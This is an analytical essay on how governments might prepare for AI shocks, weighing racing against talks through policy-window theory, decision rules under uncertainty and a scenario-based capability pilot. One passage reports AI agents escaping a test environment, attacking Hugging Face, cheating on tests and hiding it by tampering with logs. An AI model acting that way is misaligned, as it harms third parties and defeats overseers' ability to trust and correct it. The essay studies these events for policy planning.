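# Preparing for AI shocks whose political effects cannot be predicted in advance

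## AI shocks and why their political effects are hard to predict

An AI shock is a sudden, widely noticed event involving artificial intelligence that changes what governments consider urgent. It can be an accident, an attack, deliberate misuse, or a leap in what AI systems can do. Many people who work on AI policy expect such events to matter a great deal, because the gravest risks of AI sound remote until something goes wrong. A bad enough scare might push rival governments to cooperate, as many of these people hope, but it might also convince each government that it must not fall behind its rivals in developing such a dangerous technology.

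Racing here means that states respond to a shock by speeding up their AI development, hoarding AI capability or securing it against rivals, for example by banning chip sales to a competitor. Talks means that they respond by negotiating limits, notifications or other joint measures with rivals, such as a promise to tell them about serious accidents. A state can do either, both or neither (it might sue the company at fault, for instance), so anyone who wants to predict a shock's political effect has to predict racing and talks separately.

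In one week in November 2026, the US tightened restrictions on AI chip sales and reached an agreement with China on military AI. On Monday the 16th, the US Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule on the sale of advanced AI chips. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the rule restricts sales to data centres in countries under US arms embargoes, including China. It also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. On Thursday, President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the deal in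 a television interview on Friday. He also said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and he saw no conflict between the two positions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing the Chinese state agency Xinhua, reports that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

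### Policy windows

The standard account of why some alarms change policy and others fade comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who described three streams. The first is problems, which a disaster, a statistic or a policy failure can make impossible to ignore. The second is solutions that experts have already worked out and that look feasible and affordable. The third is politics, which covers the public mood, who holds office and which interest groups support a change. When all three coincide, a policy window opens, a short period in which large changes are possible. Someone, whom Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur, must still push a particular solution through before the window closes.

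In The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, Ben Norman applies the model to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Thousands of researchers signed open letters about AI risk, European legislators amended the EU's AI Act, and several governments set up AI safety institutes. No binding international agreement followed, and the UK's summit at Bletchley Park ended in a non-binding declaration.

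Kingdon's model is about when change becomes possible, not which change happens. A chip restriction is as much a ready solution as a draft treaty, and it may have an advantage because one government can adopt it alone. The November chip rule was an "interim final" rule, which, as Johnson explains, lets the Commerce Department bypass much of the normal rulemaking process. A joint measure needs favourable politics in two countries in the same few months. One would therefore expect racing measures to come first after a shock and talks later, if at all. The autumn of 2026 does not fit this expectation very well, since the US and China agreed on an alert channel for AI incidents in September, some weeks before the chip rule.

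### The Hugging Face attack and its aftermath

The main shock of 2026 came in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to download. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports the figures that Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. Painter also said that the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days hiding it, partly by interfering with logs.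 He called the attack an offshoot of that larger effort.

The senators at the hearing heard the same account and drew different lessons from it. Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. Joni Ernst, also a Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but no halt, saying, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Democrat, said he and his colleagues were stuck between worrying about the harm AI could do and worrying about falling behind China. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China would be so permissive, and asked why a government that restricts the internet so tightly would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. If Gallego is right, China has its own reasons to want controls, and the attack is a reason to approach it.

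Outside the hearing, people drew still more lessons from the break-in. Hugging Face's security team had first tried to investigate it with a model from a leading American company, but the model's guardrails blocked the work, so the team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, emphasized that American models had broken in and a Chinese one had helped investigate. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded that limits on American models were "only making ourselves less competitive". ECNS, a Chinese state news service, repeated the remark in *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November, instead blamed a company culture that put growth before safety, as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues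 OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He counted the attack as one of 80 known incidents.

A single commentator could hold both views. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* treats the attack as evidence that the two countries share an interest in strict safeguards, perhaps even in regulating the pace of development. The essay also argues that China is more likely to cooperate if the US is comfortably ahead, so even people who want cooperation should want to protect the American lead.

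Governments and companies also responded in mixed ways. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August. A broader pause followed in September, after the company found further misconduct by its agents. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, head of the rival developer Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside the labs and for coordination on the speed of progress, first within the industry and then between countries. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, used much the same slogan. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that a Republican-led Senate investigation of the breach was under way, and ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) described separate demands for information from both parties.

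At his September summit with Xi, Trump agreed to the alert channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A few days later, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditing. The Associated Press used the term "self-police" in its headline. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, which Xi chaired, Trump said the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said that its bad elements needed careful managing.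 The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports these remarks alongside Xi's calls for international cooperation. As of late November, the two leaders expected to meet once more in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The evidence is thin that the July attack caused both the chip rule, which could be classed as racing, and the alert channel, which could be classed as talks. Chip restrictions were already in place well before July. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had eased the review of licences for some chips bound for China, and in guidance dated 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips. The November rule came a few days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen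 Huang, resigned in a scandal that involved suspected diversion of chips to China and allegations of Chinese spying, which Beijing calls a smear. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* quotes the bureau as saying that the rule was meant to stop Chinese firms from getting around existing controls by renting computing power abroad. Johnson connects the rule to growing concern about AI-assisted hacking, so the attack may have helped create the conditions for it.

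By then two alarms had overlapped, and people also used the newer one, the Nvidia affair. Croucher (2026), in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, took it as a reason to accelerate. The affair also sharpened a quarrel inside the administration. According to News' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026), Bessent accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of resisting tougher export controls, and Trump defended Lutnick as a man trying not to damage relations with China. Predicting how the US will respond to a shock therefore depends partly on predicting who will win such disputes.

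The talks are also hard to attribute to the attack. Trump and Xi began their series of meetings in Beijing in May, two months before the attack. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists tariffs, investment and a trade truce among the results, alongside better communication on AI risks. The leaders might have agreed on a channel in September even without the July attack.

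### What past warning events suggest

One way to do better is to look at older alarms. Norman's review in The Option Space asks when a "warning shot", an event that makes an extreme future risk salient to policymakers and the public, leads to an international agreement. He chose cases that are well documented, discrete, often cited in discussions of AI governance, and different from one another in how much cooperation followed. The main ones are the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the discovery of the ozone hole, and COVID-19. He finds that agreement is more likely when five conditions already hold:

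- **Existing institutions.** Some body has both the technical expertise and the diplomatic standing to convene states and draft texts quickly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was that body after Chernobyl, when states concluded two conventions within five months.
- **Clear attribution.** The evidence of what caused the harm is unambiguous. Radioactive fallout pointed to a Soviet reactor, whereas the origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute.
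- **Cross-border harm.** The damage reaches several countries directly, so that they have a shared stake.
- **Aligned politics.** Incentives are strong enough to overcome the usual obstacles, such as rivalry between great powers. In the ozone case the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes for the chemicals at fault and stopped opposing regulation.
- **Available solutions.** A technical or policy response is ready to use.

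Three Mile Island is the case that produced no treaty. On 28 March 1979, a cooling malfunction, made worse by mechanical failures and operators' mistakes, caused a partial meltdown at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier. The American response was large. A presidential commission's report led the federal regulator to reform operator training and emergency planning, and the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors compared plants and pressured the weaker ones.

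After the Three Mile Island accident, France and the Netherlands sent observers, Germans demonstrated, and the US State Department passed official reports to many countries. The IAEA reassessed its safety standards, which stayed voluntary, and in 1982 it began sending review teams to plants whose governments invited them. Norman argues that no treaty followed because no harm had crossed a border and because the accident had exposed gaps in American regulation, which Americans could close themselves. The accident did have a delayed international effect. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators around the world modelled a new international association on the American institute. An analyst assessing Three Mile Island in 1980 would have recorded no international result, and would have had to revise that assessment by the end of the decade.

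The five conditions are a sensible list of things to work on before a crisis but, as Norman himself says, they are a rough map rather than a predictive model. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and he has four main cases, which he picked partly because people in AI governance already talk about them. He names others that he left out, including acid rain, the 1973 oil shock and the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, any of which might change the list. Fukushima, which he mentions in passing, is a difficult case because the 2011 accident had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl and the IAEA was there to respond, but the outcome was a non-binding action plan.

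Norman also had the benefit of hindsight when he wrote "yes" under "aligned politics" for the ozone treaty. The Reagan administration firmly opposed regulation, and its support for a strong treaty came as a surprise, so anyone making the same judgement in 1984 would probably have written "no".

His five conditions also cover only agreements. He does not set out to explain racing, although his material includes an example of it. During COVID-19, scientists shared genomic data across borders while wealthy countries bought up a disproportionate share of the vaccines. Even a perfect version of his conditions would answer only half of the question of what states do after a shock.

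Applying these conditions to the Hugging Face attack still takes judgement. Attribution was clear, since OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. The other conditions look weak, because AI has no counterpart to the IAEA, the direct harm fell on one company, American politics was divided, and the proposals in circulation mostly concerned domestic liability. This would have suggested an outcome like that of 1979, with investigations at home and no agreement abroad. The investigations did follow, but so did an alert channel with China, about ten weeks later. Whether the prediction failed depends on whether a channel counts as an agreement and whether the attack had much to do with it, and people can reasonably disagree on both.

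### Can attribution and the identity of the victims predict the response?

A critic could say that shocks are more predictable than this suggests, because we can already predict a good deal from who caused the harm and who suffered it. Damage from a rival's system should lead to racing. Unintended damage that spreads across borders should lead to talks. When a company harms citizens or firms in its own country, lawsuits and hearings should follow. The record fits this rule fairly well. Three Mile Island remained a domestic issue, while Chernobyl became an international one. The Hugging Face attack, which an American lab's agents carried out, led to a Senate investigation and a lawsuit by California. The Nvidia scandal, with its alleged Chinese connection, came just before tighter chip controls.

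The rule deserves some weight, because it would be odd to treat racing and talks as equally likely after an attack that investigators convincingly trace to a rival government. But it predicts one response better than it rules out the other. It is right about the November chip rule, but it gave no reason to expect that Trump and Xi would agree on human control of military AI three days later. Attribution did not settle the political response to the Hugging Face attack either, since Ernst and Peters knew that the agents were American and still worried about China. Attribution can also come late or never. An AI incident may have several causes, including the model's behaviour, the way a company deployed it and an outsider's misuse, and governments that distrust each other can blame whichever one suits them.

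A larger difficulty is that the culprit and the victims become known only after the shock. Even a flawless rule for predicting the political response from these two facts would be useless beforehand, unless somebody could also predict which kind of shock was coming. By the time the facts are known, the policy window may already be open, and the solutions Kingdon describes have to exist by then.

Officials and funders therefore have to choose their preparations without knowing whether the next shock will lead governments to race, to negotiate, or to do both in the same week. They could pay for tools to check compliance with rules that no one has agreed yet, a direct line to a rival government, common definitions of an incident, briefings for the people who will have to decide, or draft texts prepared in advance. Some of these would be useful whether governments raced or negotiated, but others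 might be wasted or might help the side that wants to race. The practical problem is to tell which are which before the shock.

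## What it means for a preparation to keep its value either way

Planners who cannot tell whether a shock will lead to racing or talks often look for preparations that are "no-regret", "robust" or "flexible". These words stand for different rules, though people use them almost interchangeably, and planners who apply different rules to the same facts can choose different preparations.

The rules exist because the textbook method of choosing requires probabilities. A planner lists the possible futures and gives each a probability. For each option, the planner multiplies the probability of each future by what the option would yield in it, then adds up the results to get the option's expected value. The planner picks the option with the highest expected value. This works for a fire insurer, which has records of many thousands of fires, but it fails under deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One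 Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study, uses that term for cases where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model of how events cause one another, the probabilities that go into the model, or the value of the outcomes.

AI shocks seem to qualify on all three counts. People disagree about the model, for example over whether attribution predicts a government's response. The senators who heard the same testimony about the Hugging Face attack would not agree on values either, because they weighed harm from AI against falling behind China differently. Waiting for better knowledge is also risky. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point out in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that by the time anyone properly understands what AI systems can do and what effects they have, it may be too late to intervene effectively.

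### Four rules and an invented example

Suppose a government can fund at most one of three preparations. The payoffs below are invented, only to show how the rules work. They are net of cost, and doing nothing counts as zero. The treaty text is very useful if talks begin but does some harm in a race, perhaps because a rival learns from it which limits the government would accept. The verification tools are nearly as useful in talks and have a minor use at home in a race. The crisis channel helps in both futures, and slightly more in a race, when misunderstandings are more dangerous.

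| Preparation | Payoff in talks | Payoff in racing | Regret in talks | Regret in racing | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty text | 10 | −2 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Verification tools | 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Crisis channel | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Regret is the gap between what a choice yields in a given future and what the best choice for that future would have yielded. In the racing future, the best choice is the channel, which yields 5, so a government that bought verification tools and got 1 has a regret of 4.

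Planners usually call a preparation "no-regret" if it helps at least somewhat in every future they consider. The verification tools and the channel pass this test, but the treaty text fails because it loses 2 in the racing future. The name is misleading, because regret means that another choice would have done better, and that is true of the verification tools in both futures. The test rules out harmful preparations but doesn't rank the ones that pass.

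Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. The worst payoffs are −2 for the text, 1 for verification, 4 for the channel and 0 for doing nothing, so the maximin choice is the channel. Because only the worst payoffs count, the choice would be the same even if the text were worth 1,000 in talks.

Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here it picks the verification tools, whose largest regret is 4. The rule suits a government that wants to avoid being badly wrong in hindsight, but Lempert and colleagues, citing the statistician L. J. Savage, note that it often fails to give a single best answer and that participants can manipulate it. For example, without the treaty text on the list, the best payoff in talks falls to 8, and verification and the channel tie with a largest regret of 4 each. An official who disliked the channel could therefore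 make verification win outright by proposing a treaty text that nobody meant to buy.

Which preparation has the highest expected value depends on the chance of talks. It is the channel if that chance is below 0.5, verification between 0.5 and 0.6, and the text above 0.6.

Option value comes from paying now to be able to act later. Suppose the chance of talks is 0.5 and the government could wait to see whether they happened before it chose. It would get 10 half the time and 5 half the time, an average of 7.5, compared with at most 4.5 if it chose now. The ability to wait is therefore worth up to 3. Few governments could build verification tools from nothing in the weeks after a shock, so they would have to pay for this ability beforehand, for example by keeping a small engineering team that could expand quickly. Firms use real options analysis to price this kind of flexibility in factories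 and research. The flexibility is worth paying for only if the government finds out in time to act whether talks will happen.

### When a preparation changes the odds

In the table, what the government does has no effect on which future occurs, but a crisis channel might make talks more likely by getting officials on both sides used to dealing with each other. Suppose talks are worth 20 more than racing, not counting the payoffs in the table, and the channel raises the probability of talks by 0.05. This adds 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the channel's value.

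An extra 1 is enough to knock verification out of the running under expected value. The channel now wins whenever the chance of talks without it is below about 0.61, the text wins above that, and the verification tools never come first. (The calculation also subtracts 0.05, because the channel itself pays slightly less in talks than in racing.)

This result assumes that only the channel encourages talks. Verification tools might also encourage them by making a deal look enforceable, and a treaty text might discourage them if a rival saw the text as an attempt to constrain it. These effects are hard to measure, and the parties may also dispute the figure of 20, which is a value judgement. Still, if the difference between the futures is much larger than the payoffs within them, even a small assumed influence on which future occurs can outweigh everything else in the table.

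### Robust decision making

Real problems have many more than two possible futures. Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues propose, replaces the table with a computer model that can generate hundreds or even millions of scenarios. An analyst suggests a strategy, and the computer searches for futures in which the strategy has high regret. Participants then decide whether those futures are plausible, redesign the strategy to cope with them, and search again. The aim is a strategy that has small regret across a wide range of plausible futures, judged by the standards of parties who want different things.

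The RAND team tried this on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. One of their strategies set a fixed pollution target for rich and poor regions alike. In one future the computer found, cutting pollution in the poorer regions cost about ten times as much as in the past, and the strategy wrecked those regions' growth. The team then tried a version, Safety Valve, that relaxed the target whenever the cost passed 1% of GDP. It did better, but still had high regret in 51 of 2,278 scenarios.

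The team brought in probabilities only at this point. They asked how likely the 51 bad scenarios would have to be before someone should prefer the best alternative strategy, rather than asking experts how likely each scenario was. Each of the 51 would have to be nearly ten times as likely as any scenario outside the 51. This is a break-even figure, like the 0.5 and 0.6 in the invented example. At that ratio, the 51 scenarios have a combined probability of only about 19%, so an official who thought there was a one-in-four chance of ending up in one of them ought to switch to the alternative.

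### Signposts

A plan can also keep its value by changing. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes plans that include rules for revising them. Planners choose the information they will track (signposts) and the critical values at which they will act (triggers). "Signpost" can cover both, meaning a condition agreed in advance that triggers a change of plan.

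One example is a plan for the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water for dry periods. Climate change may one day force the government to raise the lake's level considerably, which would be expensive and would destroy shallow habitats. Since this is unlikely to be necessary before about 2080, the plan starts with more efficient water use, which people with different political outlooks could accept. It also restricts building outside the dikes, so that a later government can still raise the lake. And it calls for the plan to raise the lake to be ready in case what Kingdon called a policy window opens, for instance in a dry year, when the public is more likely to support the work.

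Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge three difficulties. Most measures take time to carry out, so the trigger has to come well before the need. Some signals, such as peak river flows, vary so much from year to year that a real change is hard to detect, and slow-moving indicators such as land use work better. Policymakers also sometimes keep their targets vague, which makes it hard to judge whether a measure is still adequate.

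Timing is even harder with AI shocks, because sea levels rise over decades while a policy window may last a few months. A useful signpost would have to be visible to officials within days. For example (again invented), a government could decide in advance to release money for verification tools as soon as the two leaders announce any joint rule on AI, and to add staff to the crisis channel as soon as either side tightens chip controls. In November 2026 both signposts would have appeared within three days. The plan would still have worked as long as it had not treated them as opposites.

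Existing AI rules rarely go this far. Kolt and colleagues compared four prominent frameworks from the US, China and the EU and found that all of them can be changed, but none specifies what information would prompt a change. It is unclear, for instance, what the EU would have to learn before it added a system to its list of high-risk uses. They do not think this is necessarily a defect, because detailed rules cannot anticipate every contingency. That seems fair for a law meant to last many years, but vagueness is more harmful when officials have to respond in days. Somebody must also collect the information, and *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* raises the question of who should monitor what, when and for whom. "For whom" is difficult to settle between rival governments, since each may prefer not to share what it sees.

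### Do these methods hide probabilities?

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask in *Tough enough?* whether the appeal of robust decision making depends on the probabilities it claims to do without. The invented example shows how it could. Suppose an analyst adds a third future, in which states race and negotiate at once and a rival uses the verification tools to spy. The payoffs there are 1 for the text, −4 for verification, 3 for the channel and 0 for nothing. The largest regret of the verification tools rises from 4 to 7, while the channel's stays at 6, so the channel is now the minimax-regret choice. Verification also stops being a no-regret preparation. Adding the third future changed the choice even though the analyst never gave it a probability.

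Lempert and colleagues advise analysts to include doubtful futures rather than risk leaving out important ones, and to discard the implausible ones later. But discarding a future as implausible requires judging its probability. Their results also depended on which futures they included, since the break-even ratio for Safety Valve fell from nearly ten to five after they added technological surprises.

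The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who applies maximin or minimax regret mechanically and claims to have avoided probabilities. It is weaker against the break-even method, which uses probabilities explicitly at the end and doesn't require them to be as precise. In the original two-future example, an official who puts the chance of talks at 0.1 and another who puts it at 0.45 disagree a great deal, but both should buy the channel. If a third puts it at 0.7 and wants the treaty text, all three can see that their choice depends on whether the chance is above the break-even point.

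### Mediocre options and bold bets

Mogensen and Thorstad also question why anyone should settle for a good enough option instead of seeking the best one while accounting for robustness. The verification tools are not the best option in either future, and a critic could call them mediocre. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso defend settling in *What Makes A Good Decision?* (2011). They argue that under this kind of uncertainty, people who aim for the maximum may be deceiving themselves, and should instead decide what outcome would be satisfactory and pick the option that delivers it in the widest set of circumstances. Much then depends on who decides what is satisfactory. If a payoff of 1 is enough, both verification and the channel deliver it in both futures. If the minimum is 4, only the channel does, and if it is 6, no option does.

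A robust option can be an ambitious one. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, assembled 100 models of the economy and the climate, worked out the best emissions policy for each, and tested every policy in every model. The policy with the smallest maximum regret eliminated carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than a policy that gave all the models equal probability and maximised the average result. The robust policy cut emissions faster because emitting 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused, on average, about four times as much regret as emitting that much too little. Similarly, if being unprepared for AI talks that could have succeeded is much worse than preparing for talks that never happen, the robust preparation may also be ambitious.

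Lempert and colleagues accept that robustness does not suit everyone. Entrepreneurs, or leaders who regard the status quo as a failure, may care most about the few futures in which they could gain a great deal. Someone who believes that a treaty in the next policy window would prevent a catastrophe is in a similar position. If the text is worth 40 in talks instead of 10, expected value favours it once the chance of talks exceeds about 0.16. Minimax regret also favours the text, because its largest regret is still 7, while the verification tools' largest regret rises to 32. Of the three rules, only maximin still favours the channel.

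This bet is attractive because the text does little harm if it fails. If that harm were 30 in racing instead of 2, the chance of talks would have to be almost 0.5 for the bet to have the higher expected value, and verification would again be the minimax-regret choice. So the harm a proposal could do in a rival's hands matters as well as its promise, and a break-even rule can also help to weigh that risk.

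A government can also split its money between preparations. If payoffs rise in proportion to spending, putting three-quarters into verification tools and a quarter into the channel yields 7 in talks and 2 in racing. The regret is 3 in either future, less than the largest regret that any single option could bring. A planner who trusted a particular probability for each future would gain nothing from splitting, because no mix has a higher expected value than the best option in it. Splitting makes sense if the planner has no such probability, or if the first money spent on each preparation does the most good.

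Lempert and colleagues describe a broader mix of actions to influence the future, hedges to limit the damage if it turns out badly, and signposts for when to change course. A government might run a crisis channel partly to encourage talks, and also fund a cheap draft treaty in case a large opportunity arises. Real preparations do not divide as neatly as the invented ones, however. Half a crisis channel may be worth nothing, whereas a first draft of a treaty may provide most of the value of a finished one at a fraction of the cost. Choosing a real portfolio would require estimates for many preparations across many scenarios, which a 2026 capability-planning pilot aimed to produce.

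## Ranking government preparations across many scenarios

The pilot borrows a method from defence and homeland security planning. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) ask what a government would have to be able to do in each of many AI crises, without trying to work out which crisis is most likely. They then look for the abilities that recur across the crises. They call these abilities capabilities, so in this section a capability is something a government can do, such as shutting down a data centre, rather than something an AI system can do.

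Governments more often rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top of the list. Mengesha and colleagues think this works badly for AI, and one of their examples is the UK's pandemic preparation.

### The UK's influenza plan

From 2005 until just before COVID-19, British risk assessments consistently described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency facing the country. The 2019 assessment put deaths in a reasonable worst case at 820,000, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024). The health department based a second scenario, for other new infectious diseases, on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, and that scenario's worst case in 2019 was 200 deaths. No scenario covered a new disease other than influenza that spread as widely as influenza. COVID-19 was such a disease, and by June 2023 the UK had recorded more than 225,000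 deaths involving it.

The government had meant its 2011 influenza strategy to be adaptable to other diseases. But planners assumed that nobody could stop the virus from spreading, and aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. Contact tracing was routine for rare, dangerous infections, but they had not prepared to do it on the scale of a pandemic. When COVID-19 arrived, ministers virtually abandoned the strategy and improvised a lockdown.

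Hallett criticises the government for treating influenza as representative of every other pandemic, though she accepts that it is still the greatest pandemic risk. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the inquiry that planning to manage deaths instead of preventing them was a bigger error than planning for the wrong virus. He had an obvious interest in blaming a strategy he inherited, although he had been responsible for it for about 18 months. Still, a dozen more scenarios would have helped little if all of them had assumed that the disease would spread unchecked.

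Katharine Hammond, who ran the office that produced the risk assessments, said it lacked the capacity to plan for multiple pandemic scenarios. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that nobody could keep a specific response ready for every eventuality, but that some generic capabilities are useful in many. Hallett recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios and reconsidering the national emergency strategy at least every three years. The AI pilot is an attempt to identify these generic capabilities, but it soon ran into the same lack of capacity that Hammond described.

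### How the pilot works

The team began with four classes of threat: loss of control over AI systems, concentration of power through AI, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI. For each class they chose three axes with two values each, which gives eight combinations, and looked for a scenario to fit each one. They drew the axes from a list of six:

- whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread
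- whether the harm is tangible
- whether AI has begun to improve itself
- whether the AI acts alone or needs human approval
- whether anyone intends the outcome
- whether whoever uses the AI has authority to use it for that purpose

The cyber scenarios, for example, vary by whether the harm is deliberate, how widely available the AI system is, and whether it needs human approval to act. One scenario therefore has to involve a deliberate attack using a widely available system that acts without approval, and another has to involve an accident with a closely held system that needs approval.

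The grid is meant to make the selection of scenarios less arbitrary. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism, which skewed the list. Their paper gives the size of their own library as 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, they chose the more severe, so the library leans towards worse cases.

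The team wrote each capability as a function plus a target. "Contain" plus "deployment", for instance, means cutting off an AI system that is already in use. This produced 65 capabilities, to be rated in every scenario. The rater first answers three yes-or-no questions, called gates. A capability is applicable if it meets a need the scenario creates, deployable if a competent government could improvise it in time, and necessary if the response would fail without it because nothing could realistically replace it. The rater then scores effectiveness from 1 (negligible) to 3 (major), and side effects from 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (severe). Side effects are severe if they last for years after the government withdraws the measure, or if they harm people who were in little danger to begin with.

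A government can then apply whichever decision rule suits its aims:

| Rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It is applicable and at least partly effective, and its side effects are not severe |
| Decisive only | Its effectiveness is major and its side effects are not severe |
| Do no harm | It is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It is necessary and at least partly effective |
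| Worst case | It passes the load-bearing test in a scenario rated existential, the highest level of severity |

A capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it counts. Here is how the no-regret score would work for cutting off computing power, with invented scenarios and ratings:

| Invented scenario | Applicable | Effectiveness | Side effects | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
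| An AI agent copies itself onto rented servers | Yes | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Criminals use a rented AI model to attack hospitals | Yes | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| A faulty AI system has already wiped bank records | Yes | 1 | 2 | No |
| Plotters use AI across most of a country's data centres to seize power | Yes | 2 | 3 | No |
| Terrorists design a pathogen with a model on their own computers | No | – | – | No |

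The capability counts in two of five scenarios, so its score is 0.4. This score is a less strict test than the usual no-regret test, because a capability could score 0.9 and still do severe harm in the remaining tenth of scenarios.

None of the five rules uses the deployable gate, which separately tests whether the government has to prepare the capability in advance. If officials could build the capability during the crisis, it may not be worth buying now, however high its score.

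### What the pilot found

Members of the team, rather than outside experts, rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mengesha and colleagues blame a shortage of person-hours, call their collection of ratings "underpowered", and say they do not hold the results strongly. The scores are best read as a demonstration of the method.

Institutional mobilisation (organising the government) and international joint action ranked at or near the top under most of the scoring rules. When only decisive measures counted, mobilisation's score fell to 0.04, or about one scenario in 28, because it helps a little in almost every scenario but rarely ends a crisis. Cutting off a deployed AI system is useful in fewer scenarios but can end a crisis, and its score rose to 0.32, or about nine in 28, the highest under that rule.

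Most rules gave nearly the same order, so Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government might be able to act before it has settled its attitude to risk, if the pattern survives a fuller study. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the five rules use the same threshold for effectiveness, a score of at least 2. A capability that often meets this threshold has an advantage under all four, and the one rule with a higher threshold produced a different order.

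Some of the loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, and by the team's definition of "necessary", a government with only 11 of those 12 would still fail. If that is right, a government that ranks capabilities one at a time could fund the top five and gain almost nothing in the scenarios it fears most. I would not put much weight on the figure of 12, because it depends on one or two people's judgements about what a government could do without in a crisis that has never happened.

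Governments would generally need to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. The shortfall was largest for loss of control. In 62% of the pairings of a capability with a loss-of-control scenario, the capability was needed but a government could not improvise it. The figure for cyber threats was 36%, because existing institutions could meet more of the need. The team recommends that governments start with coordination, which is fairly cheap, by naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking their standing contacts with AI companies and allied regulators.

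The method gives every scenario equal weight but, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge, the mix of scenarios in the library then determines how much each kind of scenario counts. The ranking therefore still depends on hidden assumptions about how likely each kind is.

### Adding the reaction of rival states

None of the six axes describes how rival governments react. The team could define a scenario on every axis without deciding whether the US and China would race, talk or do both. The ranking therefore cannot yet show which preparations would stay useful in all three cases.

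This makes the high score for international joint action hard to interpret. Allies might keep acting together during a race, but joint action with a rival would first require successful talks. The rating instructions may also inflate the score. Raters assume that the government acts in good faith and that any later measures a capability relies on are already in place. This is reasonable for judging one capability at a time, but in a race those measures may depend on a rival that refuses to take them. Institutional mobilisation looks safer, because a government can organise itself whatever its rivals do.

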